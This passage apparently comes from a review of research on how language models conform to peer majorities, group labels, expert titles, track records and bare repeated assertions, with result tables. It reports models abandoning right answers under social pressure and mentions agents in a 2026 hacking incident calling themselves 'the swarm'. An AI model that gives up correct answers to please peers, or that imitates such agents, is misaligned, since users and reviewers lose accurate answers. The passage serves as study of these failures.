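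In either case, the models followed AI majorities more than human ones. This counts against the idea that conformity to peers is the same as *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Soffer and colleagues point out that a model that had learned to please people should follow human majorities most. They think a more likely source is the training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders.

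The human subjects in the study by Abrams and colleagues followed their in-group about seven times as often as the out-group, whereas the models followed theirs about twice as often on average, and about four times as often with the colour labels. The comparison is loose because psychology and ancient history are meaningful labels. A student in a psychology experiment might reasonably expect psychology students to know better what to do, so the human figures may combine group loyalty with a judgement of competence.

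Soffer and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the membership statement leads to something like self-categorisation, in which people see themselves as members of a group, or only to a shallow association between a label and an expected answer. The word "Blue" appears both in the model's instructions and beside the peers' answers, and this match may be enough to influence the model's answer. One could test this by using a match with no social meaning, for instance by telling the model that its answer sheet is blue and marking the peers' sheets as blue or green.

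Some of the measured conformity comes from models that had no firm answer to abandon. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and those lucky guesses stay in the sample. Guessing can't explain the gap between groups, since the same kinds of trial went into both conditions. In the unlabelled condition, models typically solved about half of the questions alone in the combinations of model and task with conformity above 32%, compared with 69% in the rest. This suggests that peer answers have the most effect where a model is least reliable.

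The models are also fairly old, the newest from 2025, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. When Soffer and colleagues asked for reasoning first, most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from zero.

Agents may come up with group labels on their own. The agents involved in the 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective", according to an investigation that Soffer and colleagues cite. It is still unknown whether names that agents choose for themselves have the same effect as assigned ones.

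### When the correct answer comes from an outsider

In Asch's experiments, one truthful ally greatly reduced a subject's errors. Soffer and colleagues looked for the same effect by having one of the seven peers, the fourth to answer, give the correct answer. Without group labels, the average conformity rate rose only slightly, from 13.3% to 14.1%, but the effect varied with model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less when they had an ally, while five of the eight smaller models conformed more, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate rose by 9.6 percentage points.

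More allies did reduce conformity. For the larger models, it fell steadily from 7.1% with no ally to 0.3% with four. For the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it was still 11.5% with two allies, then dropped to 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four. Four allies out of seven are a majority, so the smaller models seem to give up the wrong answer mainly when it has lost its lead or is about to, whereas Asch's subjects needed only to see somebody else disagree.

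Adding group labels to both sides produced a stranger result:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When an outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong in-group majority, the models chose the wrong answer more often than when nobody gave the correct answer. The rate of wrong answers rose by 4.6 points, even though the majority had shrunk from seven peers to six. The increase appeared with all three kinds of group and was largest for the colour groups, where the rate reached 22.5%.

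The out-group discount may explain this. When all seven peers are outsiders, the model discounts their wrong answer and is less likely to choose it. When the ally is the only outsider, the discount applies to the correct answer instead, because giving it means agreeing with a member of Green against six members of Blue.

The same reasoning fits the drop from 7.6% to 5.2%, where the model's own group gives the correct answer and outsiders give the wrong one. When the ally and the majority have the same label, the label doesn't distinguish the two answers, and the ally made no significant difference in both such cases. Soffer and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an ally from the opposite group amplifying the majority's effect, but the discount accounts for it without assuming that the ally changes how the model treats the majority.

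This matters for systems that use a differently built agent to check the others. Suppose six agents from one developer approve a change to a program, and an agent from another developer finds a bug in it. If the prompt labels each agent by its developer, the correct objection may make a seventh agent from the first developer more likely to approve the change.

Soffer and colleagues raise a similar concern about a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved something, but their evidence for this case is weaker. A correct human ally raised conformity to a wrong AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from just above zero to 5 points. With so many tests and no correction for multiple comparisons, a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be chance. The ally also gave only an answer letter in all of these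 trials, whereas a human reviewer would normally explain the bug.

### A peer's text under the reader's own name

An agent in a debate usually sees its own previous answer alongside those of its peers. Batra and colleagues tested how much the label on the agent's own answer matters. They took prompts from the first round of debate in which at least one peer disagreed with the agent. Each prompt labelled one response as the agent's own most recent opinion and the others as coming from other agents. The researchers then swapped the agent's response with a disagreeing peer's, without changing the labels or the wording, so that the peer's argument appeared as the agent's own and vice versa.

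They placed the agent's own slot before the peers' responses in some runs and after them in others, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of position. They measured both effects as changes in the adoption margin.

| Model | Effect of the "own" label | Effect of position | An even choice becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.749 | −0.019 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.086 | +0.024 | 75% |
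| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.302 | −0.032 | 79% |

The last column shows how often a model that had been equally likely to choose either answer would now choose the relabelled one. The effect of position was about 40 times smaller in every model and did not have a consistent direction.

The design rules out several other explanations. The two arguments are the same before and after the exchange, so neither can gain from better wording or more detail. All the agents in a debate were copies of one model, so the agent was also unlikely to recognise its own writing by its style. In a group of different models, an agent might notice the exchange from the style, and a false label could have less effect.

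However, the exchange both adds the label "own" to the peer's text and removes it from the agent's real text. The measured shift combines both effects, so it doesn't show how much influence a peer would gain if its text appeared under the agent's name while the agent's real answer stayed correctly labelled. That prompt would contain two conflicting opinions attributed to the same agent, and a model might respond differently to the contradiction.

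The label's effect may have causes other than favouritism. An agent that has already worked through a problem has some reason to keep its conclusion, and when a text attributes an opinion to a speaker, the speaker usually goes on to defend it. A model trained to continue text would therefore tend to defend any view the prompt attributes to it, even one it never gave.

Soffer and colleagues' models answered in a fresh context and did not see the correct answer they had given alone. Judging by the size of the shift in the experiment by Batra and colleagues, the models might have resisted the seven peers more often if they had seen that answer. An agent in a real debate normally does see its earlier answer, so conformity rates there could be lower than the 13.3% that Soffer and colleagues found, as long as the record of what the agent said is accurate.

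## Expert titles, track records and long arguments

agent_57's invented history shows that colleagues backed its proposals. It doesn't show that agent_57 was ever right, because a meeting time or a wall colour has no right answer. Even where a question has one, a vote records what the group preferred, and a group can prefer a mistake. Past support is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the group usually votes well.

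A track record is a direct claim about a speaker's accuracy, whereas a reader has to guess how often people with a given title are right. A reader can also infer competence from the message itself, because a careful or merely long argument may look like the work of a capable speaker. This inference doesn't require a label, so its effect is hard to separate from the ordinary effect of a good argument.

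### Disagreement from an expert and from nobody in particular

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, by Tang and Lin, is the most thorough test of an expert label. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions (890 from medicine, 299 from science and 800 from contract law), each with an excerpt that should settle the answer. In one branch, an anonymous assistant disagreed with the model's first answer. In another, the assistant that disagreed was described as specialised in the subject, such as medicine. Neither assistant gave a reason. A third branch, for reflection, only asked the model to reconsider the question using the excerpt. This branch measures how often a model changes its answer merely because it answers twice, which happens fairly often at the temperature of 0.7 that Tang and Lin used.

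| Model | Answers changed after reflection | After anonymous disagreement | After expert disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4% | 11.5% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The expert label increased the number of changed answers in four of the five models and reduced it in Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the label had a smaller effect than the disagreement itself in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

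How often the models changed their answers depended strongly on whether they had first answered "yes" or "no", which the averages don't show. When an expert disagreed, GPT-4o-mini changed 27% of its "yes" answers but only 5% of its "no" answers, while Mistral-7B changed 12% of its "yes" answers and 32% of its "no" answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found a similar asymmetry in their experiments on peer pressure. The asymmetry doesn't explain the label's effect, because in the four models where the label increased changes overall, it increased them for both "yes" and "no" answers.

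### When changing an answer pays

With only two options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong and a wrong one always becomes right, so a short calculation gives the net result. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, h the harmful revision rate and b the beneficial revision rate. The model loses ah and gains (1 − a)b, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah.

This is positive only when

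b/h > a/(1 − a).

At 90% accuracy, the break-even ratio given earlier, a/(1 − a), is nine. A model that changes 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones has a ratio of only four. Out of 1,000 answers, it loses 45 right ones and gains 20.

None of the five models reached the ratio it needed when an expert disagreed:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers changed (h) | Wrong answers changed (b) | b/h | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy, in points |
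|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

The two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost the least accuracy. They changed their answers about as often as GPT-4o-mini did, but more of their changes corrected mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 was barely more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and when the disagreement was anonymous, it changed wrong answers less often than right ones (16.1% against 22.0%).

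Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions. Three of them again fell short of the ratio they needed. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, needed a ratio of 8.3 and reached 11.0. That ratio is based on only seven changed answers, three from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, so the result mainly shows that the model rarely changed its answers.

These losses probably overstate the harm of listening to real experts. The source in this experiment always contradicts the model, so it is right only when the model is wrong, which happens 10% to 17% of the time for the five main models. A real expert would usually agree with a model that is right 90% of the time.

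Suppose the expert is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the two would disagree on 180, and each would be right on 90 of those. The a in the formula should then be the model's accuracy on the disputed questions, which is 50%, so the ratio needed is 1 instead of 9. If the expert were right only 70% of the time, the two would disagree on 340 questions and the model would be right on 270 of them, so the ratio needed would be about 3.9. Whether the model would do better to change its answer thus depends on the source's accuracy, which can't be determined from the label "specialised in medicine".

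### What the label adds

The losses in the table reflect the effects of both the disagreement and the title. Tang and Lin compared the expert branch with the anonymous one to isolate the title's effect.

| Model | Label's effect on changed answers, in points | Label's effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
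| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

For Mistral-7B and Claude Sonnet 4, the expert title's effects on accuracy are too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4 lost more accuracy than any other model when an expert disagreed, but it lost about as much when the disagreement was anonymous, so the title does not explain the loss.

The number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm, as results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B show. The label increased changes by about five points in both models. In Llama, it mostly affected right answers, raising the share that changed from 10.1% to 15.5%, while the share of wrong answers that changed rose only from 57.7% to 62.0%. In Mistral, the share of wrong answers that changed rose from 48.8% to 65.6%, which almost offset the additional right answers the model lost.

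Claude Sonnet 4's result also depends on the subject. Without the legal questions, the label reduced its changes by 2.5 points and raised its accuracy by 3.5 points. The label may make the model reread the excerpt, which would help when the excerpt is easy to interpret. Tang and Lin suggest a similar explanation for Gemini 2.0 Flash but did not test it.

Adding a sentence about the source could also lead models to change their answers, whatever the sentence says. To test this, Tang and Lin replaced the expert description with a neutral one of similar length, which said that the other assistant had answered in a separate session earlier that day. GPT-5.6-terra, one of the newer models, changed 6.8% of its answers with no description, 10.0% with the neutral one and 13.6% with the expert one, so almost half of the apparent effect of expertise came from adding a description of any kind. For GPT-4o-mini,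 the neutral description accounted for about a third. The remaining effect of expertise was significant in both models, though only just in GPT-5.6-terra (p = 0.049). It was not significant in the other five models tested with this control.

### The same argument from two sources

Colleagues who disagree normally give reasons, and another test by Tang and Lin included them. They had GPT-4o-mini write a two-sentence argument for each answer, then attributed the same argument to the anonymous source in one prompt and to the expert in the other. The main experiment had used varying amounts of filler to make the prompts similar in length. This test used none, so the two prompts differed only in the sentence that described the source as specialised.

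The label increased the share of answers changed by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It lowered their accuracy by 4.8, 3.2 and 2.8 points respectively, although only GPT-4o-mini's loss is clearly different from zero. That loss equals the model's increase in changed answers, so the net effect of the additional changes was entirely harmful.

The four newer models showed increases of 1.2 to 2.4 points. None is significant by itself, but they average 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 3.3. The label therefore seems to affect newer models less, though it still does some harm. Improvement may not be steady, because in the test without arguments GPT-5.6-terra's label effect was 6.8 points, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

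The newer models were also less likely to switch to a wrong answer when the expert argued for it. The three older models abandoned 16% to 28% of their right answers, while the four newer models abandoned 5% to 10%. Tang and Lin tested the two groups at different times, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is much larger than the label's effect in either group.

These prompts did not show the model its earlier answer as its own previous message, whereas an ordinary debate does. The experiment by Batra and colleagues suggests that models give an answer more weight when it is labeled as their own, so an expert title might change fewer answers in an ordinary debate than it did here.

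### Judges, mentors and team leaders

Many titles, such as "team leader", indicate rank rather than knowledge. The psychologists French and Raven distinguished several kinds of social power, including *legitimate* power, which comes from a formal position, *referent* power, which comes from personal respect, and *expert* power, which comes from knowledge or skill. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to conversations between two agents.

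Choi and colleagues gave one agent the role "General Public" and the other one of nine titles. The two agents discussed for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better, a question with no agreed right answer. At intervals, the researchers asked each agent to score both texts out of ten, without adding the scores to the conversation. They measured how often the General Public agent shared the preference that the titled agent held after its first message. The table gives the average rise in agreement between the first turn and the fourth, calculated from the rates they report for each title. FairEval and Topical-Chat are the two sets of writing samples.

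| Kind of power | Titles | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | judge, foreman, management | +1.6 | +10.0 | +10.4 | +10.6 |
| Referent | supervisor, leader, mentor | +8.4 | +18.3 | +11.7 | +9.4 |
| Expert | specialist, expert, attorney | +7.9 | +14.4 | +10.4 | +8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones in both models. The averages support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where the three kinds hardly differ and legitimate titles rank first on Topical-Chat. DeepSeek R1 had little room to show a difference because its agents already agreed in 78% to 93% of cases at the first turn. The categories are also loose. A supervisor, for instance, holds a formal position, and the title does not obviously suggest personal respect.

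Agreement changed little after the fourth turn, so eight more turns of conversation gave the titled agent hardly any additional influence.

The second experiment reveals more about how the influence arises. Choi and colleagues took finished conversations between two General Public agents, changed only the second agent's title and asked for the scores again. On FairEval, the second GPT-4o agent shared the first agent's opening preference 91% of the time when both were General Public, but 54% as a judge and 65% as an expert. The conversations were identical, so the title changed the preference of the agent that held it. Choi and colleagues infer that titled agents keep to their own view while the untitled agent adapts. A title in an agent's own instructions may therefore make that agent more influential even if the other agents ignore the title.

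Some of GPT-4o's drop from 91% may come from ties rather than from firmness, because giving both texts the same score counted as a different preference from choosing one. GPT-4o's titled agents gave equal scores in 12% to 45% of cases in the first experiment. DeepSeek R1 rarely gave ties, and its drop was smaller, from 94% to between 80% and 88% on FairEval, with no clear drop on Topical-Chat.

Qu and colleagues tested how titles of rank affect a model's answers to questions with right answers. In one setup, three of the model's six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" or "research director" raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the beneficial revision rate from 32.7% to 30.4%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, a title raised the harmful revision rate only from 62.9%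 to 65.0%. The effect may be smaller in this case because a unanimous group leaves less for a title to add.

They then varied the number of titled peers from one to five. As the number rose, models changed to the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the peers without titles always gave the opposite answer, so the number of peers supporting the titled peers' answer also rose from one of six to five of six. That change could account for most or all of the increase. Running the same splits without titles would show how much the titles added.

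The two figures are similar, so the combination of rank and numbers pulled models towards a wrong answer about as strongly as towards a right one.

Other studies suggest that the effect of a title depends on what it implies. Mammen and colleagues (2026), cited by Tang and Lin, found that misleading endorsements did more damage when the endorser had greater stated expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared friends, human experts and other models as sources in binary decisions, and concluded that human experts matter more than other LLMs. Soffer and colleagues found a preference for AI majorities over human ones, but the human peers in their study had no stated expertise, so the two results needn't conflict.

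Soffer and colleagues also labelled peers as safety-aligned, a credential with little bearing on the questions. The label changed how often the models conformed overall, but the models still followed their own group more than the other group. The credential and the group label therefore seem to have partly separate effects.

### A professor with a poor record

In most of these experiments, the model has to infer a peer's accuracy from a title. Batra and colleagues instead gave the peer's status and track record in the same sentence. Their prompt contained a question, the model's previous argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. It described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The six resulting descriptions had the same number of tokens, and a seventh version of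 the prompt had no description.

| Model | From member of the public to professor | From poor record to strong record | Professor with a poor record, compared with no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.08 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.01 | +0.88 | −0.99 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.79 | +1.91 | −0.97 |

The figures are changes in the adoption margin. For Llama-3.1-8B, making the speaker a professor would raise a 50% chance of adoption to just over 50%, while replacing a poor track record with a strong one would raise it to 71%. Gemma-4-E4B responds much more to status. The professor title would raise the same 50% chance to 69%, and the stronger record would raise it to 87%.

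A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of choosing the professor's answer would fall from 50% to 27%. The title didn't soften the effect of a poor record. Among peers with poor records, replacing a member of the public with a professor made no measurable difference in Qwen3.5-9B and lowered the margin by 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 in Gemma-4-E4B. Perhaps errors count more against someone who is expected to know the answer, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

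The comparison somewhat favours the record. "Poor" and "strong" are opposite ends of a scale of accuracy, whereas "member of the public" and "professor" contrast less directly, since a member of the public might be right quite often. The larger contrast would probably have the larger effect even if models gave titles and records similar weight.

Batra and colleagues addressed part of this problem by intervening inside the models. A model represents the text of a prompt as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers took activations from a prompt with one description, inserted them just before the answer in a run with another description, and measured how the margin changed. They then rescaled the change in activations to be the same size for status and record. The record still had about four times the effect of status in Qwen3.5-9B, 14 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4 times in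 Gemma-4-E4B. Changes of equal size don't necessarily carry equal information about accuracy, so the objection still applies, though less strongly.

They also checked whether Qwen3.5-9B's activations represented the peer's title. Given one prompt with a professor and one without, a simple classifier used the activations to identify the professor's prompt 85% of the time. The information was available to the model but hardly affected its answer.

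This is hard to reconcile with Tang and Lin's results for the same Llama model. In their experiment, calling the source specialised raised the share of changed answers by 5.2 points and moved the model's relative preference for "yes" or "no" about 0.5 further towards the source's answer, on a logarithmic scale similar to the adoption margin. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, the professor's title moved the adoption margin by 0.01. A likely reason is that the comparisons differed. Tang and Lin compared an expert with a source that had no description, so part of their effect may come from having any description at all. Batra and colleagues compared two descriptions, both of which said that the peer's record was unknown. That phrase may make a model less likely to infer accuracy from the title than a prompt that doesn't mention a record.

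Tang and Lin combined the expert label with statements about the expert's reliability. They told the models in one version that the expert "may be wrong", and in another that the expert had answered similar questions correctly. The table shows how often the models changed their answers in each version.

| Model | Expert with a good record | Expert | Expert who may be wrong | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
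| GPT-5.6-terra | 15.2% | 13.6% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 7.4% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

All five models followed the expert most when the description mentioned a good record and least when it said the expert may be wrong. The increase for a good record was significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.5, but the decrease for an expert who may be wrong was significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash.

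That decrease is surprisingly large, given that any source may be wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4, the warning cut the share of answers changed from 7.8% to 1.4%, far below the rate for a source with no description, while the statement about past success raised it by only one percentage point. A model estimating the expert's accuracy would have more reason to respond to a history of correct answers than to a reminder that experts are fallible. It could reasonably treat the warning as a hint that the prompt writer doubts the expert. It could also be responding to the word "wrong" next to the source's answer, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

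A model that is only told a peer has "a strong track record" has no earlier answers to check the claim against. In BenchForm's Doubt protocol, however, models could see their peers' earlier answers, and those were enough to make the models distrust the peers' later, correct answers.

### Competence inferred from the message

A capable peer can also be persuasive without any label. Ko and colleagues used larger and smaller models as peers but never told the representative agent which was which. In the main comparison, three of its five peers were told to argue for a particular wrong answer. As the representative, Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy when those three peers were the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model than when they were copies of itself. Qwen2.5-14B was more accurate with 7-billion-parameter peers than with copies of itself. Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters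 showed the same pattern.

Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", meaning expertise that an agent infers from the quality of a message. The evidence does not establish that the agent made this inference. The representative may have found the larger model's argument better without drawing any conclusion about who wrote it, in which case the effect came from the argument rather than the speaker.

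Small models may also have been weak opponents in the experiment by Ko and colleagues because they failed to argue for their assigned answer, rather than because they seemed less expert. Tang and Lin found that when GPT-4o-mini had to argue for a wrong answer, its arguments often drifted back to the right one, and they had to write a stricter prompt to prevent this.

Capability can't be the whole explanation. On several tasks, Qwen2.5-14B misled the Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. A Qwen2.5-14B representative also tended to be more accurate when its opponents were other models, including more capable ones, than when they were also Qwen2.5-14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that models find arguments from their own family more persuasive because of similar training or style. This resembles the preference for a model's own family in the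 previous section, except that here no label revealed the family.

Accuracy also fell on most tasks as a misleading peer's argument got longer. Ko and colleagues gave the representative five peers, one of them misleading, and varied that peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the others normally wrote one sentence each. The clearest results come from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, so the text doesn't contain the answer and the right response is "unknown". In the others, the text settles the answer. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 to 4 points across both kinds. Qwen2.5-14B lost almost nothing on the ambiguous questions but about 10 points on those the text settled.

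In human groups, the people who talk most are often seen as leaders, which psychologists call the *babble hypothesis*. Ko and colleagues see a parallel in their result, but three paragraphs can contain more reasons than one sentence, and a longer message takes up more of the representative's context. A fairer test of length would expand the argument without adding reasons, for example by restating the same point in different words. Comparing that version with the full three paragraphs would show how much of the effect comes from the additional content.

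Argument length doesn't explain the result for larger peers. Replacing a small model with a larger one usually added fewer than ten words to the arguments, while going from one-sentence to three-sentence arguments more than doubled the word count.

In their last test, three misleading peers stressed their own experience and authority, used formal logic and evidence, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles made the peers more effective against Qwen2.5-7B than neutral arguments did, and on some BBQ questions the model became slightly more accurate. Qwen2.5-14B was more susceptible. Claims of authority and appeals to logic lowered its accuracy in every subject area of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. All three styles lowered its accuracy on the ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on BBQ questions whose text settled the answer.

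In an appeal to authority, the speaker gives itself a title. This experiment probably underestimates the effect of such a claim, because the instructions for the neutral peers also encouraged them to persuade by any means, and some explicitly allowed "fake authority" or fictional sources. Some of the neutral arguments may therefore have claimed expertise too, which would reduce the difference between the two conditions.

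## How much of the effect needs a speaker

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, an anonymous objection usually changed more answers than the additional number changed by giving the objector an expert title. But an anonymous assistant is still a speaker, and Hu and Qu asked what happens without one. They argue that a typical conformity prompt both names somebody and asserts an answer. Earlier benchmarks varied the two together, so a model that changed its answer may have been responding to the person or to the words.

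In one condition, Qu and colleagues kept the speakers but removed the answer by having all six peers say they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers. Hu and Qu, who both worked on that study, then kept the answer and removed the speakers. They call the harmful revision that remains the *speaker-free floor*.

### Deleting the speaker

Each trial had four steps:

1. The model reads a multiple-choice question. The researchers record the probability it gives each option letter, rescaled to add up to one, and take the most probable letter as its answer.
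2. They choose the wrong option that the model rated highest, here called X.
3. They show the model its first answer and six lines asserting X, then ask the question again.
4. They record the probabilities a second time.

In the speaker-free condition, all six lines read "The answer is X." and the heading describes them only as text that appeared before the final answer. In the other conditions, the lines are attributed to numbered people ("Person 1: The answer is X"), to named people who hedge a little ("Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is X") or to a panel of expert professors. Two baselines include no answer. One is an instruction to double-check, and the other is a set of six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully.

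The six open-weight models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and each answered 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Their first answers were correct in 6,860 of the 15,000 cases, and the table shows how many of those became wrong. The last column comes from a version in which the six lines asserted the correct option.

| What the model read | Harmful revision, lines assert a wrong option | Harmful revision, lines assert the right option |
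|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% (no option asserted) | – |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% (no option asserted) | – |
| Answer with no speaker | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% |
| Named people | 66.8% | 16.2% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 15.7% |

With no speaker, the models still gave up two thirds of their right answers. Numbered people had less effect than no speaker, named people had about the same effect, and the expert panel added 12.9 percentage points. Hu and Qu conclude that most apparent conformity does not need a speaker. Qu and colleagues had attributed a harmful revision rate of 62.9% to peer influence, but the same four models average about 66% without any peers in Hu and Qu's study.

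The last column complicates this conclusion, because without a speaker, the models changed a right answer 25.7% of the time after reading six lines that agreed with it. They can't have been following the text in those cases. Perhaps a block of identical lines disrupts their answers, or being asked again suggests that the first answer was wrong.

Subtracting the last column from the middle one gives the effect of changing which option the lines assert, with the format held constant. It is 40.8 points with no speaker, 32.6 with numbered people, 50.6 with named people and 63.7 with the expert panel. This difference combines the pull of a wrong answer with the support of a right one, so it measures something slightly different from the harmful revision rates. The no-speaker effect is still the largest part, but the panel adds 22.9 points instead of 12.9, and named people add 9.8 instead of almost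 nothing. The speaker therefore seems to matter more than the harmful revision rates alone suggest.

Disturbance probably explains little of what happens when the lines are wrong. Among answers that flipped, the average probability of the asserted option rose from 0.06 to 0.85, so most of the models moved to the option they had just read. In 77.1% of flips, the model gave its new wrong answer a probability above 0.9.

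### Testing the floor

The floor does not depend on identical wording. Harmful revision was 65.9% when Hu and Qu phrased each of the six lines differently, and 60.7% when the lines gave a random wrong option instead of the one the model favoured. The floor also does not come only from questions on which the model was guessing. Even answers that began with a probability above 0.99 flipped 52% to 70% of the time.

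In another control, the six lines asserted an option that did not exist, such as "(E)" on a question with options A to D. Harmful revision fell to 15.2%, within the range of the two baselines. This is good evidence that six lines formatted as answers do not by themselves disrupt a model's choice. It is weaker evidence that models reject an impossible answer, because the researchers recorded probabilities only for the letters offered, so a model that would have written "E" was counted as choosing one of those letters.

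They also hid the options from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each free-form answer matched the correct one. With no speaker, harmful revision was 75.4%, higher than in the main experiment. But the models lost about 49% of their right answers when they were simply asked to double-check, so the gap between the two conditions was only 26.5 points, compared with 56 in the multiple-choice experiment. The effect without a speaker therefore exists outside multiple choice, but it is smaller than the 75.4% figure implies. The expert panel added only 2.1 points when the options were hidden.

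A further test kept six identical assertions and changed only a short phrase saying where they came from. It used the same two models on two of the datasets.

| Stated source of the six lines | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| A person | 91.5% |
| A database | 85.3% |
| An expert | 98.7% |
| A retrieved reference | 98.9% |
| An unrelated random string | 52.0% |

When the lines had no source, models already abandoned their right answers so often that attributing the lines to an expert could hardly raise the rate. The clearest result is that the rate fell by 45 points when the prompt called the lines an unrelated random string. Even then, the lines made the models abandon half of their right answers. The way a prompt describes a text can therefore matter a great deal, even when the text needs no speaker to have an effect. Hu and Qu take the drop as a sign that models treat the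 lines as evidence, a reading that the next section examines.

Deleting the names may not remove every speaker, because a model trained to be helpful could still take the lines as the view of whoever is asking the question. When the researchers asked models to explain why they had changed their answers in the speaker-free condition, 2.9% of the explanations appealed to other people or a consensus. This counts slightly against the idea that the models imagined a speaker, but the explanations are poor evidence either way. Only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered, while 95.0% justified the new answer from the content of the question.

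### One line repeated, or several people

Hu and Qu varied the number of lines to separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of speakers. One version repeated "The answer is X" without a speaker, and the other attributed each line to a different named person.

| Number of lines | Same line repeated, no speaker | Different speakers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 51.3% | 40.3 |
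| 2 | 83.0% | 67.2% | 15.8 |
| 3 | 81.4% | 68.6% | 12.8 |
| 6 | 74.7% | 62.7% | 12.0 |

At every length, the line caused more harmful revision with no speaker than when the same number of people said it. The first row has no repetition, so its 40-point gap comes entirely from naming a speaker before the line, which made the models much less likely to accept it.

Unexpectedly, each extra copy of the line weakened the claim. Hu and Qu suggest that a single bare line works as a concise cue, while many identical lines begin to look like interference. With different speakers, the rate rises up to three speakers and then falls. Hu and Qu therefore claim only that the rate stayed higher for the repeated line than for different speakers, not that there is a dose curve, in which each additional line would have a predictable effect.

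The falling rate also counts against their suggestion that models treat repeated assertions as additional independent evidence, because six copies should then persuade more than one. Repetition did help in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, where a second copy of a claim overcame a rival claim from a government agency. Perhaps a second copy matters most when two claims in the context compete. In the six-copy experiment, the only rival was the model's own answer.

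The exact level of the floor is not very meaningful. Six bare lines gave 74.7% in this experiment and 97.0% in the test of stated sources, with the same two models and two datasets. This 22-point gap presumably comes from differences in the surrounding prompt, and it is larger than the average effect of adding an expert panel. Hu and Qu warn against comparing levels across these experiments.

### The expert panel's effect varies by model

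The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows harmful revision when all six lines assert a wrong option.

| Model | No speaker | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.0% | 48.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
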